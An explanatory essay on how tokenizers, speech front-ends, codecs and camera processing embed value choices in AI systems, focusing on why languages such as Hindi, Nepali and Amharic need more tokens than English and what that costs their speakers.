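# Tokenizers, codecs and sensor defaults as hidden value choices in AI systems

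## What is decided before a model is trained

AI models work on numbers. A language model such as Gemini takes a list of whole numbers that stand for pieces of text, a speech recogniser takes a table of sound energies, and a model that describes pictures takes the brightness values of pixels. Other programs and devices must first convert writing, sound and light into these numbers. A *tokenizer* cuts text into *tokens*, pieces from a fixed list. A *speech front-end* turns a sound wave into the numbers a speech model receives. A *codec* compresses sound or images and restores them, usually with some loss. Inside a camera, an *image signal processor* turns raw sensor readings into a finished picture.

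Each of these is a *preprocessing step*, a fixed operation on text, sound or images that runs before a model receives them. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model and normally leaves these operations unchanged. But their makers tuned them on particular material or people. A tokenizer's makers counted pieces of words in a body of text, and a codec's makers played compressed recordings to listeners and asked how they sounded. The *reference population* of a component is the people, texts, voices, faces or viewers on which its makers tuned it or judged it good enough. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026), which argues that developers should treat tokenizers as core design decisions, gives the example of a tokenizer with 60,000 entries, built from 25 gigabytes of biomedical literature to capture compounds such as "immunohistochemistry". Such a tokenizer splits a pathologist's notes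 into relatively few pieces, but it probably doesn't do the same for a love letter.

### One question and one photograph

Suppose a woman photographs a rash on her forearm and asks her phone, aloud, whether she should see a doctor.

Her voice reaches a microphone, and the phone measures the air pressure thousands of times a second. The phone's maker has already decided how much to boost a quiet voice and what to suppress as background noise. If the sound then crosses a network, a codec compresses it. Engineers in a standards body wrote the codec's rules, often years before anyone had this use in mind, and the app or the phone company chose the data rate. The AI developer's service then processes the audio again. According to Google's documentation, its Gemini service merges all channels into one, reduces the sound to 16 kilobits per second and counts 32 tokens for each second of audio, or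 1,920 a minute.

The next step depends on the model. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, has a front-end that other developers often reuse. According to *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization for Whisper-Based Children's ASR* (2026), it cuts the recording into overlapping 25-millisecond slices, one starting every 10 milliseconds. It measures the power at each frequency in a slice and pools the results into 80 bands along the mel scale, which follows listeners' judgements of pitch. It then takes logarithms to approximate the way people hear loudness. The Swiss open model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) instead uses a codec, WavTokenizer, that replaces every 600 sound samples with one code from a list of 4,096.

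Each point on a typical phone's camera sensor records only red, green or blue light. The image signal processor fills in the missing colours, sets the exposure and white balance, and smooths away grain, using settings from the phone's maker and its chip supplier. A codec such as JPEG then compresses the image, commonly storing colour at lower resolution than brightness. A committee designed JPEG, but the phone or messaging app sets how heavily the image is compressed.

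When the picture reaches the model, software shrinks it again by a rule the developer set. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the rule for Google DeepMind's open Gemma 4 models. Each image gets a budget of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens, and the software scales it to a grid of 48-pixel squares that fits the budget. At 280 tokens, a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels becomes 912 by 672, about a twentieth as many pixels. If the woman types her question, a tokenizer splits that up too, using a list of 262,000 entries that the Gemma team took from Gemini.

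So the team that trains the model picks only a few of the settings between the forearm and the model, and it inherits even some of those. For *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), the South Korean company Naver adopted an audio encoder (the part of a model that processes sound) whose makers had started from Whisper's. An encoder works properly only on input in the format it was trained on, so Naver also inherited Whisper's 25-millisecond slices and 10-millisecond steps.

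### When a setting is also a value choice

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) borrows a working definition of value from the design writers Batya Friedman and David Hendry: "what is important to people in their lives", especially in matters of right and wrong. A technical setting is a *value choice* in that sense when somebody could have chosen a different setting and the one chosen favours some people over others in something they care about, such as price or being understood.

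Alternatives are usually easy to find. In the Gemma 4 family, the two smallest models receive mel bands, while the 12-billion-parameter model receives raw sound in 40-millisecond chunks of 640 numbers each. The same team built both, so the mel scale is optional. Showing that it is also a value choice would require evidence that it serves some voices worse than raw sound does. The published scores can't provide that evidence, because the 12-billion-parameter model differs from the two smaller ones in size and much else.

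A value choice can be unintentional. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) makes this point about the whole discipline, arguing that people accept hidden values by default and have to notice them before they can choose. *Apertus 1.5* says its developers took WavTokenizer because it produces a single stream of codes, which left the training software unchanged, while other neural codecs produce several parallel streams. That is a good software reason, but the choice also determined how much of every speaker's voice is preserved.

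Some writers use the idea more broadly. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) counts technical choices as value-laden because they tend to promote characteristics the builders find desirable, which can include purely scientific virtues. The narrower test is more useful here because it can rule settings out, whereas nearly every setting passes the broader one.

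### Longer text and lost sound

Preprocessing can harm people in two different ways, and the tokenizer's is the milder. Computers store text as bytes, numbers from 0 to 255. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper by Radford, Wu and colleagues on OpenAI's GPT-2, describes a tokenizer whose list starts with the 256 possible bytes. Longer pieces are added by byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly joins pieces that often appear next to each other. Because all text is stored as bytes, this tokenizer can represent any text. Earlier systems often lost information by converting everything to lower case or replacing unknown words with a marker. The documentation of *tiktoken*, a later OpenAI tokenizer program, describes byte-pair encoding as "reversible and lossless" and gives the average token length as about four bytes.

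That average covers large differences between languages. A letter of English takes one byte and a character of Hindi takes three. The word "water" is five bytes and common enough in English text to have its own entry in the tokenizer's list, so it takes one token. The Hindi word पानी has four characters and twelve bytes, and a byte-level tokenizer trained on no Hindi would use twelve tokens for it. This is the worst case, and tokenizers with large multilingual lists do much better. *TokSuite* (2025) explains that frequency in the tokenizer's own training text mostly determines which pieces enter the list. A word that never occurs there can't enter. Both words can be recovered intact from their tokens, but the Hindi speaker pays for more tokens and fills up the model's limited input sooner.

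Codecs, speech front-ends and cameras discard information. WavTokenizer, for example, replaces 600 sound samples with one of 4,096 codes. If each sample takes 16 bits, this reduces 9,600 bits to 12. Most of the 9,600 bits are redundant because speech is highly predictable, but a great many different snatches of sound still have to share each code, and they become indistinguishable once encoded.

If a tokenizer splits some text into too many tokens, the company can compensate later by changing its prices, or by building a better vocabulary and retraining the model. It cannot recover lost sound, so the speaker has to ask her question again through different equipment.

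### The data-processing inequality

Information theory has a theorem about this. *Mutual information*, written I(X;Y), measures in bits how much knowing Y reduces one's uncertainty about X. Let X be the fact of interest, Y a measurement of it, and Z whatever a program computes from Y. Then

$$X \to Y \to Z \quad\text{implies}\quad I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

The inequality means that processing a measurement can't add information about the thing measured. As *Information theory and adaptation* (2010) explains, the arrows indicate that Z can depend on X only through Y. The two sides are equal when Z keeps all the information Y had about X, which is always the case when the processing is reversible.

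Suppose X is whether a patch of skin is inflamed, at even odds, so there is one bit to learn. On a dark forearm, the sensor reading Y is 12.2 for healthy skin and 11.8 for inflamed skin. Y determines X, so I(X;Y) is one bit. If the camera then rounds to whole numbers, the recorded value Z is 12 in both cases and I(X;Z) is zero. A program given only Z can do no better than chance, however large it is or however long it is trained. On a forearm that reflects ten times as much light, the readings are 122 and 118. Rounding doesn't change them, so I(X;Z) is still one bit. The same rounding rule therefore erases the rash on the darker arm but not on the lighter one. Real cameras record finer steps and space them more closely in dark tones, so this example exaggerates the loss, but someone chooses that spacing too.

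How much the lost information matters depends on the task. In the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, cutting the image budget from 1,120 tokens to 280, a loss of about three quarters of the pixels, lowered the 31-billion-parameter model's score on MMMU Pro, a test of college-level questions with pictures, from 76.9 to 75.8. On InfographicVQA, a test of questions about dense charts and posters, the same cut lowered that model's score from 92.0 to 82.8 and the 12-billion-parameter model's score from 88.4 to 58.7.

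The theorem also assumes that no other information comes in, as *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) points out. A recogniser that has lost the difference between two consonants can often guess the word from the rest of the sentence, and the woman can mention that the rash itches. The recogniser's guesses favour common words, so they probably help least with a rare surname or an unusual drug name.

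A step that loses no information can still make data harder to use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encryption. With unlimited computing power, an encrypted message is as informative as the plain one. A human reader can use only the plain one, so decryption raises the *usable* information even though it can't raise mutual information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Kolter and Wilson, 2026) likewise argues that fixed transformations can create information for a learner with limited computing power. A reversible tokenizer may therefore leave some languages harder to learn, and a lossy front-end may help a recogniser by removing noise, but only experiments can show whether either happens.

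### Where the bias comes from

The classic taxonomy of such problems comes from *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. They call a system biased when it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, and classify bias by its origin.

*Preexisting* bias comes from society and exists before the design starts. The written web holds far more English than Yoruba, and a tokenizer that ranks pieces of text by frequency reproduces that imbalance in its vocabulary. The way a team gathers text can add further bias. For example, Radford and colleagues collected GPT-2's training text from web pages linked on the forum Reddit, using only links that had earned at least three points from other users.

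*Technical* bias comes from the limits of a device or a method, and it can arise without anyone being prejudiced. Sound sampled 16,000 times a second can't hold frequencies above 8,000 hertz. A small child's "s" has more of its energy above that limit than a grown man's, so more of it is lost.

*Emergent* bias appears in use, when the users or circumstances change. GPT-2's makers wanted a tokenizer that was a practical middle ground between single characters and whole words. When companies later began charging by the token for access to models, text that took more tokens cost more, though nobody had changed the tokenizers.

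### The objection from ordinary engineering

An engineer might reasonably find it overblown to call these settings value choices. Codec designers had to work with limited bandwidth, phone makers have to work with small batteries, and every setting leaves somebody worse off than some other setting would. If that is enough to make a setting a value choice, the term covers everything engineers do.

The philosopher Joseph Pitt makes a careful version of this complaint. *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, by Boaz Miller, reconstructs it in order to rebut it. Pitt's version starts from an argument Richard Rudner made in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has to judge how bad it would be to be wrong. An engineer who adopts a cheaper way of casting concrete ceilings, for example, has necessarily weighed money against safety. Pitt accepts this but argues that because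 all human decisions carry values in this way, finding them in technology is trivial.

Miller replies that built things last. Retrofitting the New York subway for disabled passengers is now practically impossible, although the original designers could have provided for them, and old software outlives the people who knew why it works as it does. Preprocessing steps also last, mainly because developers copy them, as Naver did with Whisper's slices. But replacing a tokenizer is much easier than rebuilding a subway, so durability answers Pitt only in part. Miller also proposes a test, under which an artifact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, the function requires certain physical features, and those features have no other reasonable justification. Most preprocessing steps fail this test, since saving bandwidth or computing time is a reasonable justification. Miller offers the test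 as sufficient but not necessary, so a codec that fails it may still embody a value, but critics can't use the test to show that it does.

Designing a codec, like timing traffic lights, involves a compromise between people's interests. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) recounts how American cities turned to traffic engineers as disinterested experts. The engineers assumed that efficient traffic was good for everybody, and their work helped shape decades of building around the car. But any timing of the lights makes somebody wait, so whoever sets it has to judge whose time counts for more. When a codec reduces quality to save bandwidth, everyone on the network shares the savings, but particular speakers may bear most of the loss in quality.

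Philosophers who hold that values belong only to people, not to codecs, can accept this reply because it concerns a decision that people made and could have made differently. The engineer is still right that where nobody has measured a difference between groups, "value choice" is a guess and "setting" is the better word.

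## How a tokenizer's vocabulary is built

To build a tokenizer's vocabulary, its makers store a body of text as bytes, split it by a fixed rule, and then join pieces that often appear side by side until the vocabulary reaches the size they want. Any of these steps can make one language need more tokens than another for the same content. A shortage of Hindi or Nepali text, the usual explanation for high token counts in those languages, is only part of the cause.

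### Characters and bytes

Unicode, the international standard for computer text, gives every character a number. UTF-8, the most common way to store these numbers, uses one byte for numbers below 128, two for the rest below 2,048, three for the rest below 65,536 and four for all others. The one-byte characters are those of ASCII, the American character set, which covers English. Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, begins at 2,304, and Ethiopic, the script used for Amharic, begins at 4,608, so their characters take three bytes each. *Bong Context* (2026), a blog post about byte-pair encoding, lists the bytes of one Hindi letter as e0, a4 and a8, in the two-digit notation that programmers use.

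Bytes per character is a poor guide to the byte length of a whole text because a character represents more in some scripts than in others. The Amharic word for water, ውሃ, has two characters, each representing a consonant and its vowel. It takes six bytes, one more than the English word. The Hindi word, पानी, takes twelve because Devanagari writes both of its vowels as separate characters.

The encoding a tokenizer starts from is a modest cause of unequal token counts between languages. Kim and Jung (2026) point out in *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* that when UTF-8 stores a character in three bytes, eight of the 24 bits only mark its length and boundaries. UTF-16 stores the same character in two bytes. Kim and Jung trained pairs of tokenizers that differed only in which of the two encodings they used for these characters. For each language, they calculated the *token premium*, the number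 of tokens a text needs in that language divided by the number its English version needs. They measured how unequal the premiums were with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when all are equal. UTF-16 lowered the coefficient by 6 to 14 percent for vocabularies of 16,000 to 64,000 entries, but by only 1.9 percent with 256,000 entries and text in 101 languages, because a vocabulary that large has room for tokens that join most of the bytes back together.

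### The splitting rule

Before counting anything, the developers use a pattern to split the text into words or word-like pieces. Later joining happens only within each piece, so a phrase such as "the cat" can't become a single token.

OpenAI has published the patterns for several generations of its models. According to OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken*, GPT-3 shared GPT-2's tokenizer, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 used one named cl100k_base, and GPT-4o used o200k_base. The website Glama has a copy of the source code with the patterns in it. Applied by hand to a few short texts, they make these cuts (a dot marks each one):

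| Text | GPT-2 | cl100k_base | o200k_base |
|---|---|---|---|
| don't | don · 't | don · 't | don't |
| DON'T | DON · ' · T | DON · 'T | DON'T |
| (water | ( · water | (water | (water |
| पानी | प · ा · न · ी | प · ान · ी | पानी |

All three patterns attach a space to the word after it, so "fresh water" becomes "fresh" and " water". In GPT-2's pattern, a word is an unbroken run of letters, with or without that space. Unicode classes Devanagari vowel signs as *combining marks*, characters that attach to a letter, and not as letters themselves. GPT-2's pattern treats them as punctuation, as it does anything that isn't a letter, a digit or a space. The pattern in cl100k_base also lets a word begin with one other character, such as an opening bracket, so a vowel sign in Hindi joins the consonant after it instead of the one it belongs to. Only the o200k_base pattern counts the marks as part of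 the word.

GPT-2's pattern lists seven endings of English contractions, including 's, 't and 'll. The next pattern also matched these endings in capital letters, and the one after that kept the ending attached to its word. According to *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025), developers used the earlier patterns without much empirical justification. A programmer commented beside the o200k_base pattern, "I think you can allocate tokens more efficiently across languages".

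Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) describe in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* how they ran into the rule while building a tokenizer for English and Nepali, which also uses Devanagari. Nepali came out at about 4.4 tokens a word. They assumed they had too little Nepali text, raised its share and retrained, then raised it again, and the figure didn't move. The reason fits in one line. If P(s) is the set of pieces that the rule cuts from a text s, and T(s) the set of tokens at the end, then

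$$|T(s)| \ge |P(s)|,$$

because every piece yields at least one token. GPT-2's rule cuts the Nepali word for "Nepali", which has six characters, into six pieces, and no amount of Nepali text can bring it below six tokens.

Regmi and colleagues then trained two tokenizers on the same 2,000 megabytes of text, half Nepali and half English, with 65,536 entries each. The only difference was whether the rule counted combining marks, as well as letters, as part of a word. *Fertility*, the average number of tokens per word, was 4.78 for Nepali under the letters-only rule and 1.58 when marks were included. Including marks raised English fertility slightly, from 1.276 to 1.303, because whole Nepali words took entries that English pieces had held. Increasing the Nepali share of the text from 5 to 95 percent lowered Nepali fertility from 4.84 to 4.76 under the letters-only rule and from 1.97 to 1.47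 with marks included.

Of the 26 languages sampled, 17 write vowels as attached signs, and the problem affected all of them. The letters-only rule split Thai into nine times as many pieces as the other rule did, and Hindi into about three times as many. Languages written in Latin, Cyrillic, Korean and Chinese characters had the same number of pieces under both rules. Amharic should also be unaffected, since its vowels are built into its characters. Arabic and Hebrew look almost unaffected in modern prose, which leaves out most vowel marks. With the marks restored, as in scripture, poetry and books for learners, a sample sentence in each language broke into more than six times as many pieces. A developer who tests on news articles would therefore miss the problem.

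The rule is still common. Of 1,345 popular text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, 63.3 percent had a letters-only rule, and these accounted for 72.5 percent of the downloads. Many of them handle only English, where the rule does no harm. Hugging Face's software applies GPT-2's pattern unless a developer switches it off, and the settings file usually doesn't mention it, so most of the developers probably didn't know they had a choice.

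Adding vocabulary entries later doesn't remove the limit set by the pre-tokenizer's rule. Chaudhary (2026) calculates in *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* that Meta's open model Llama 3 uses 2.58 times as many tokens for Nepali as for English, and that no number of new merges can bring this ratio below 2.19. Ten published extensions of Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models for other scripts had already come within 4 percent of the same kind of limit. Changing the rule and adding 32,000 entries brought the Nepali ratio down to 1.01.

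### The joining loop

Byte-pair encoding then builds the vocabulary in a loop:

1. Put the 256 possible bytes on the list, and write every piece of the training text as a row of bytes.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbours occurs inside the pieces.
3. Add the most frequent pair to the list as a new entry, and record the join, or *merge*.
4. Replace that pair with the new entry throughout the text.
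5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the list reaches its planned length.

To tokenize new text, the program cuts it by the same splitting rule and applies the recorded merges in their original order.

Suppose the training text consists of 90 copies of "water" and 10 of पानी, and the rule keeps each word whole, as o200k_base's does. Every pair in "water" occurs 90 times. In पानी, three of the four characters begin with the bytes e0 and a4, so that pair occurs 30 times. Every other pair in the word occurs 10 times.

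| Merge | Pair joined | Count | Tokens in "water" | Tokens in पानी |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | 5 | 12 |
| 1 | w + a | 90 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | wa + t | 90 | 3 | 12 |
| 3 | wat + e | 90 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | wate + r | 90 | 1 | 12 |
| 5 | e0 + a4 | 30 | 1 | 9 |
| 6 to 13 | the remaining Hindi pairs | 10 each | 1 | 1 |

After four merges, the English word is a single token and the Hindi word is still twelve. (How the program breaks ties affects the order of the merges within "water" but not their number.) A maker who stops there, with 260 entries, leaves a twelvefold difference. Nine more entries would remove it, unless the tokenizer uses GPT-2's splitting rule. The loop would then run out of pairs to join after ten merges in total, leaving पानी at four tokens, one for each piece.

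The half-finished pieces "wa", "wat" and "wate" stay on the list too, and take up room even if hardly any text ever uses them.

### Where to stop and what to count

Developers choose a vocabulary's length in advance. GPT-2's tokenizer has 50,257 entries, cl100k_base has 100,277 and o200k_base has 200,019. Because the merges come in a fixed order, a shorter vocabulary is the beginning of a longer one trained on the same text. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) describes a single trained list of 262,144 entries that was cut to make smaller versions. In a small test, the cut list was identical to one trained directly to the same length. So when developers shorten a vocabulary, they drop the pieces that were rarest in the training text, and those will often belong to the languages with the smallest share of it.

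Developers limit the size of the vocabulary because a language model stores a row of numbers for every entry and computes a score for every entry each time it generates a token. This storage and computation burden small models the most. Many compact English-centred models have only 32,000 to 50,000 entries, according to Kim and Jung.

Few developers publish the mix of text they used to build their tokenizer's vocabulary. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open-source models, is an exception. Its tokenizer was trained on about 25.2 gigabytes of text, including 9.9 of English, 5.9 of Arabic and 4.2 of code and other structured text. Sixteen more languages, from Hindi to Turkish, shared the remaining 5 or so. The team gave Arabic a large share so that the tokenizer would handle it better than general tokenizers do. It also tested early versions on its own code and on examples of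 expected uses, and added more JSON and Python when the first version handled them less efficiently than other tokenizers did. Amharic isn't among the languages listed, so an Amharic text probably takes close to three tokens a character. The mix of training text is as much a design decision as the splitting rule, and this team chose it with particular customers in mind.

*TREX* (2026), a method for choosing the language mix, produced more efficient tokenizers with unequal shares that accounted for how repetitive each script is, so equal shares for every language wouldn't be the obvious remedy.

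### Equal text, unequal counts

Unequal shares of training text don't fully explain the differences between languages. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenizers for 97 languages, each on a single language, and matched them for method, vocabulary size and amount of text (300 megabytes). They then counted the tokens each one needed for FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in about 200 languages. The counts differed widely between languages, and giving extra text to languages that need more bytes for the same content made no detectable difference.

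Giving every language a larger vocabulary lowered the token counts but did not significantly narrow the spread between languages. Setting the size separately for each language brought the counts much closer together. The team estimated how fast each language's token count falls as its vocabulary grows, calculated the vocabulary size at which that count would reach a common target, and trained new tokenizers at those sizes.

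Splitting at spaces also mattered, because languages use different numbers of spaces to express the same thing. Arnett and colleagues note that Eastern Canadian Inuktitut has a single word for "They wanted to catch a walrus". A tokenizer that splits at spaces needs at least six tokens for the English sentence. It could in principle encode the Inuktitut word as one token, though a word that specific would almost never be in the vocabulary. Tokenizers that can merge across spaces had lower token counts and a smaller spread between languages.

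Similarity between training and test text was the best single predictor in a regression, accounting for 24 percent of the variation in counts. But when the team took seven languages with especially high counts, among them Khmer, Maltese and Burmese, and retrained their tokenizers on text that matched English text in content, the counts changed by only about 1 percent. The team concludes that similarity doesn't meaningfully explain the differences. That may be right, but the experiment is a weak test because the new training text didn't significantly raise similarity, which the team measured as the share of a tokenizer's vocabulary that appears in the test sentences. This measure may also reflect how varied a language's tokens are, which would explain why it predicts the counts so well. It seems safe to say that matching the content of the training text won't close the gap.

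Similarity, token length and the proportion of spaces together accounted for only 30 percent of the variation. Even after the changes to vocabulary size and splitting, the number of bytes per character and the relative length of the same text in different languages still had significant effects. A tokenizer's maker can change only the first of these, by using a different encoding.

### How much the training text explains

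No single percentage divides the blame, because the causes multiply one another. Chaudhary makes this explicit for Nepali by writing the premium as a product:

$$\text{premium} = \text{base} \times \text{splitting factor} \times \text{vocabulary factor}.$$

The base is what the premium would be if every Nepali word were one token. The splitting factor counts the extra pieces that a tokenizer's splitting rule creates, and the vocabulary factor is the average number of tokens per piece. For Llama 3, the product is about 0.79 × 2.77 × 1.18, or 2.58. Nearly all of the increase comes from the splitting rule, so more Nepali training text would hardly help. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, has a similar premium of 2.97, but its increase comes from the vocabulary factor, which is 3.71. Its rule keeps the vowel signs, so its splitting factor is about 1. Regmi and colleagues attribute its high token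 count to a lack of Devanagari in the training text.

The base is below 1 for every tokenizer in the audit. Nepali uses fewer words than English for the same content, and with a large enough vocabulary it would also need fewer tokens. In that sense, none of the Nepali premium comes from the language itself. But no real vocabulary holds every Nepali word, and the product only breaks down a premium that has already been measured. It can't predict what a model would gain from a new rule alone, and Chaudhary found that fixing the rule without adding Nepali entries didn't lower the premium at all.

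Adding training text in a language seems to help most when there is almost none. In the Nepali experiment with the better rule, raising the language's share of the text from 5 to 20 percent brought more than half of the improvement gained by raising it to 95 percent. So for a language that the makers left out, the mix of training text is probably the main cause of a high token count. For a language with vowel signs and a GPT-2-style rule, the design of the rule matters far more than the mix. When a language has a fair amount of text and a suitable rule, any remaining excess in its token count depends mostly on how much vocabulary it gets, how UTF-8 stores its script and how it uses words and spaces.

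### Reading the mix from the merge list

Developers who keep their training text secret often publish the tokenizer so that customers can estimate what a request will cost. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Data Mixture Inference* that the order of the merges reveals the proportions of languages in the text used to train the tokenizer.

In the "water" example, the first merge was w + a, so that pair was at least as frequent as e0 + a4. Since पानी contains e0 + a4 three times, "water" must have occurred at least three times as often as पानी, so the Hindi word made up at most a quarter of the copies. Suppose the text had also contained "sky", and an outsider knew that it is a tenth as common in English as "water". If e0 + a4 came before s + k in the merge list, पानी must have occurred at least a thirtieth as often as "water". Each merge adds more limits of this kind.

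In general, let α_i be the unknown share of language i, and let c_i(p) be how often the pair p occurs in a sample of that language after all the earlier merges. If the next merge is m, then for every rival pair p

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c_i(m) \;\ge\; \sum_i \alpha_i\, c_i(p).$$

A tokenizer yields a vast number of these inequalities. Some will conflict because the samples are never exactly the text the makers used, so the method looks for the shares that violate them least. On tokenizers trained on known mixes of 112 languages, the typical error was about a hundredth of a percentage point when the samples came from the same source as the training text. When Hayase and colleagues trained tokenizers on web pages in ten languages but took their samples from Wikipedia, the typical error rose to nearly two points, which is perhaps closer to what an outsider should expect.

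"Data Mixture Inference" estimates that GPT-2's tokenizer was trained on text that was 99 percent English. For GPT-3.5's tokenizer, it estimates that the text was 63 percent code and only 3 percent in languages other than English. The non-English share rose to 39 percent for GPT-4o, with Hindi at 1.4 percent. The method found no Hindi, Arabic or Chinese in the text used for the first Llama tokenizer. Meta built the Llama 3 tokenizer by adding 27,744 merges to GPT-3.5's 100,000, and the inferred text suggests that about half of the additions were for other languages. These figures describe the tokenizer's training text, which may differ from the model's. For the first Llama, the method estimated that books made up 23 percent of the tokenizer's training text, while Meta reported 4.5 percent for the model's.

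Nepali fell from 6.98 tokens a word in cl100k_base to 2.32 in o200k_base. OpenAI had changed the splitting rule, doubled the vocabulary and, by these estimates, raised the non-English share of the tokenizer's training data about twelvefold, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one change.

A later method estimates how common each individual token was in the training text (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026, *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*). It relies on token numbers following the order of the merges, and on frequency falling with token number in much the same way across languages and subjects. In the best results, the estimates were off by about 3 percent on average. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a different question, whether a particular dataset was in the training text. According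 to Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026) in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, the evidence for this is in rare tokens, and the order of the merges is of little use. A common word would be in the vocabulary anyway, but an obscure username is probably there because some dataset repeated it many times.

All of this depends on the developer publishing the merge list. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that a model can tokenize text without its merge list, and notes that a vocabulary without the merge order is harder to exploit. Anthropic released the tokenizer for its first two generations of Claude, and the method described above put the share of languages other than English at 3.7 percent. Anthropic did not release the tokenizer for Claude 3.

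## What unequal token counts cost users

When a company charges by the token, an Amharic speaker can pay six or seven times as much as an English speaker for the same content. The extra tokens also fill the model's limited input sooner and slow down its answers. Newer vocabularies have cut the difference sharply for Hindi and other large Indian languages, but much less for Amharic, Yoruba and Guarani.

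### Measuring the premium

Let N_τ(ℓ) be the number of tokens that the tokenizer τ produces from a text in language ℓ. The token premium is then

$$P_\tau(\ell) = \frac{N_\tau(\ell)}{N_\tau(\text{English})}.$$

A premium of 1 means a language needs as many tokens as English, and a premium of 2 means it needs twice as many. The token counts have to come from parallel text, meaning the same content in both languages. If a researcher compared a Hindi newspaper with an English one, the ratio would partly reflect what each paper had covered that day. Comparing tokens per word doesn't solve this problem, because some languages put into one word what English says in several.

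Premiums measured on parallel text are still somewhat noisy. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, counted tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found premiums of 1.22 and 1.15 for two Brazilian Portuguese translations under the same tokenizer, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. Translators also tend to spell out what the original leaves implicit, which probably raises the premium slightly when the original is in English.

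Some tokenizers produce falsely low counts. Tucano, a Brazilian model with a vocabulary built from Portuguese, replaces up to half of a text in a non-Latin script with a marker for unknown text. Câmara left those results out because discarding text from the Declaration lowers its token count.

The premium also depends as much on English as on the other language. Suppose a tokenizer uses 100 tokens for an English page and 200 for its Hindi translation, and its successor uses 140 and 210. The premium falls from 2 to 1.5, but the Hindi reader pays for ten more tokens.

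### From the first measurements to 2026

Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, found that GPT-4's tokenizer used about 1.6 times as many tokens for Italian as for English and 2.6 times as many for Bulgarian. Across the tokenizers of the time, the largest ratio they found between languages was 15 to 1. The same year, other researchers tested OpenAI's paid service in 22 languages and found that speakers of many of them paid more for poorer results. These speakers also tended to live in places where the service was already harder to afford.

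The Coalition for Language Equity in AI Research (CLEAR) published a broader comparison in September 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 relays Rest of World's news report on it in *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026). Among the 20 most common languages on the internet, the language with the most tokens needed 1.5 to 5 times as many as the one with the fewest, presumably depending on the model. Across 200 languages, the gap within one model reached a factor of 17. The baseline here is the language with the fewest tokens, which may not be English, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the factor of 15 from 2023.

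CLEAR also found that a language's script matters as well as its number of speakers. Asturian, a small language of northern Spain, doesn't appear in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages that many developers train on. It still does fairly well because it uses the Latin alphabet and resembles Italian and other Romance languages that the collection covers. A tokenizer can reuse pieces learned from Italian for Asturian, but hardly any of its pieces will fit a language whose script no other language uses.

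Even in rich countries with plenty of text online, users pay more to use the latest models in their own language than in English. Silfverström (2026), in *The Nordic token tax*, sent about 3,000 sentences in English and four Nordic languages through twelve models from nine laboratories and recorded how many tokens each company billed. On encyclopedic text, the ratio of Swedish to English tokens ranged from 1.32 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.68 with the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. For Finnish, it ranged from 1.56 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to 2.00 with Kimi. The ratios were slightly lower for news text.

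A European developer's reference population may not include speakers of other European languages. The French lab Mistral's figure for Swedish was 1.41, no better than the American companies'. Its vocabulary has about 50% more entries with French letters such as é and ç than OpenAI's, but about the same number with the Swedish letters å, ä or ö.

### Who gained from newer vocabularies

Câmara's comparison covers 31 languages and seven tokenizers, including OpenAI's cl100k_base, from 2023, and o200k_base, from 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 models were still using o200k_base in July 2026. The table gives some of the premiums and the share of the excess over English that disappeared between the two versions.

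| Language | cl100k_base | o200k_base | Excess removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 5.41 | 1.53 | 88% |
| Bengali | 6.11 | 1.69 | 86% |
| Tamil | 9.55 | 2.31 | 85% |
| Swahili | 1.98 | 1.42 | 57% |
| French | 1.58 | 1.32 | 45% |
| Yoruba | 4.63 | 3.14 | 41% |
| Amharic | 9.99 | 6.76 | 36% |
| Guarani | 2.53 | 2.11 | 27% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 2.16 | 2.13 | 3% |

The Indian languages gained most, probably because OpenAI had both enlarged the vocabulary and corrected the splitting rule that cut off their vowel signs. Amharic never had that splitting problem, so only new vocabulary entries could help it, and it evidently received few. Tamil improved about as much as Hindi did, but its speakers still need more than twice as many tokens as English speakers.

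Nigerian Pidgin takes most of its words from English, but every tokenizer built for a global market used more than twice as many tokens for it as for English. The most likely reasons are that the translation spells those words differently and is longer than the original, but Câmara doesn't measure their effects separately.

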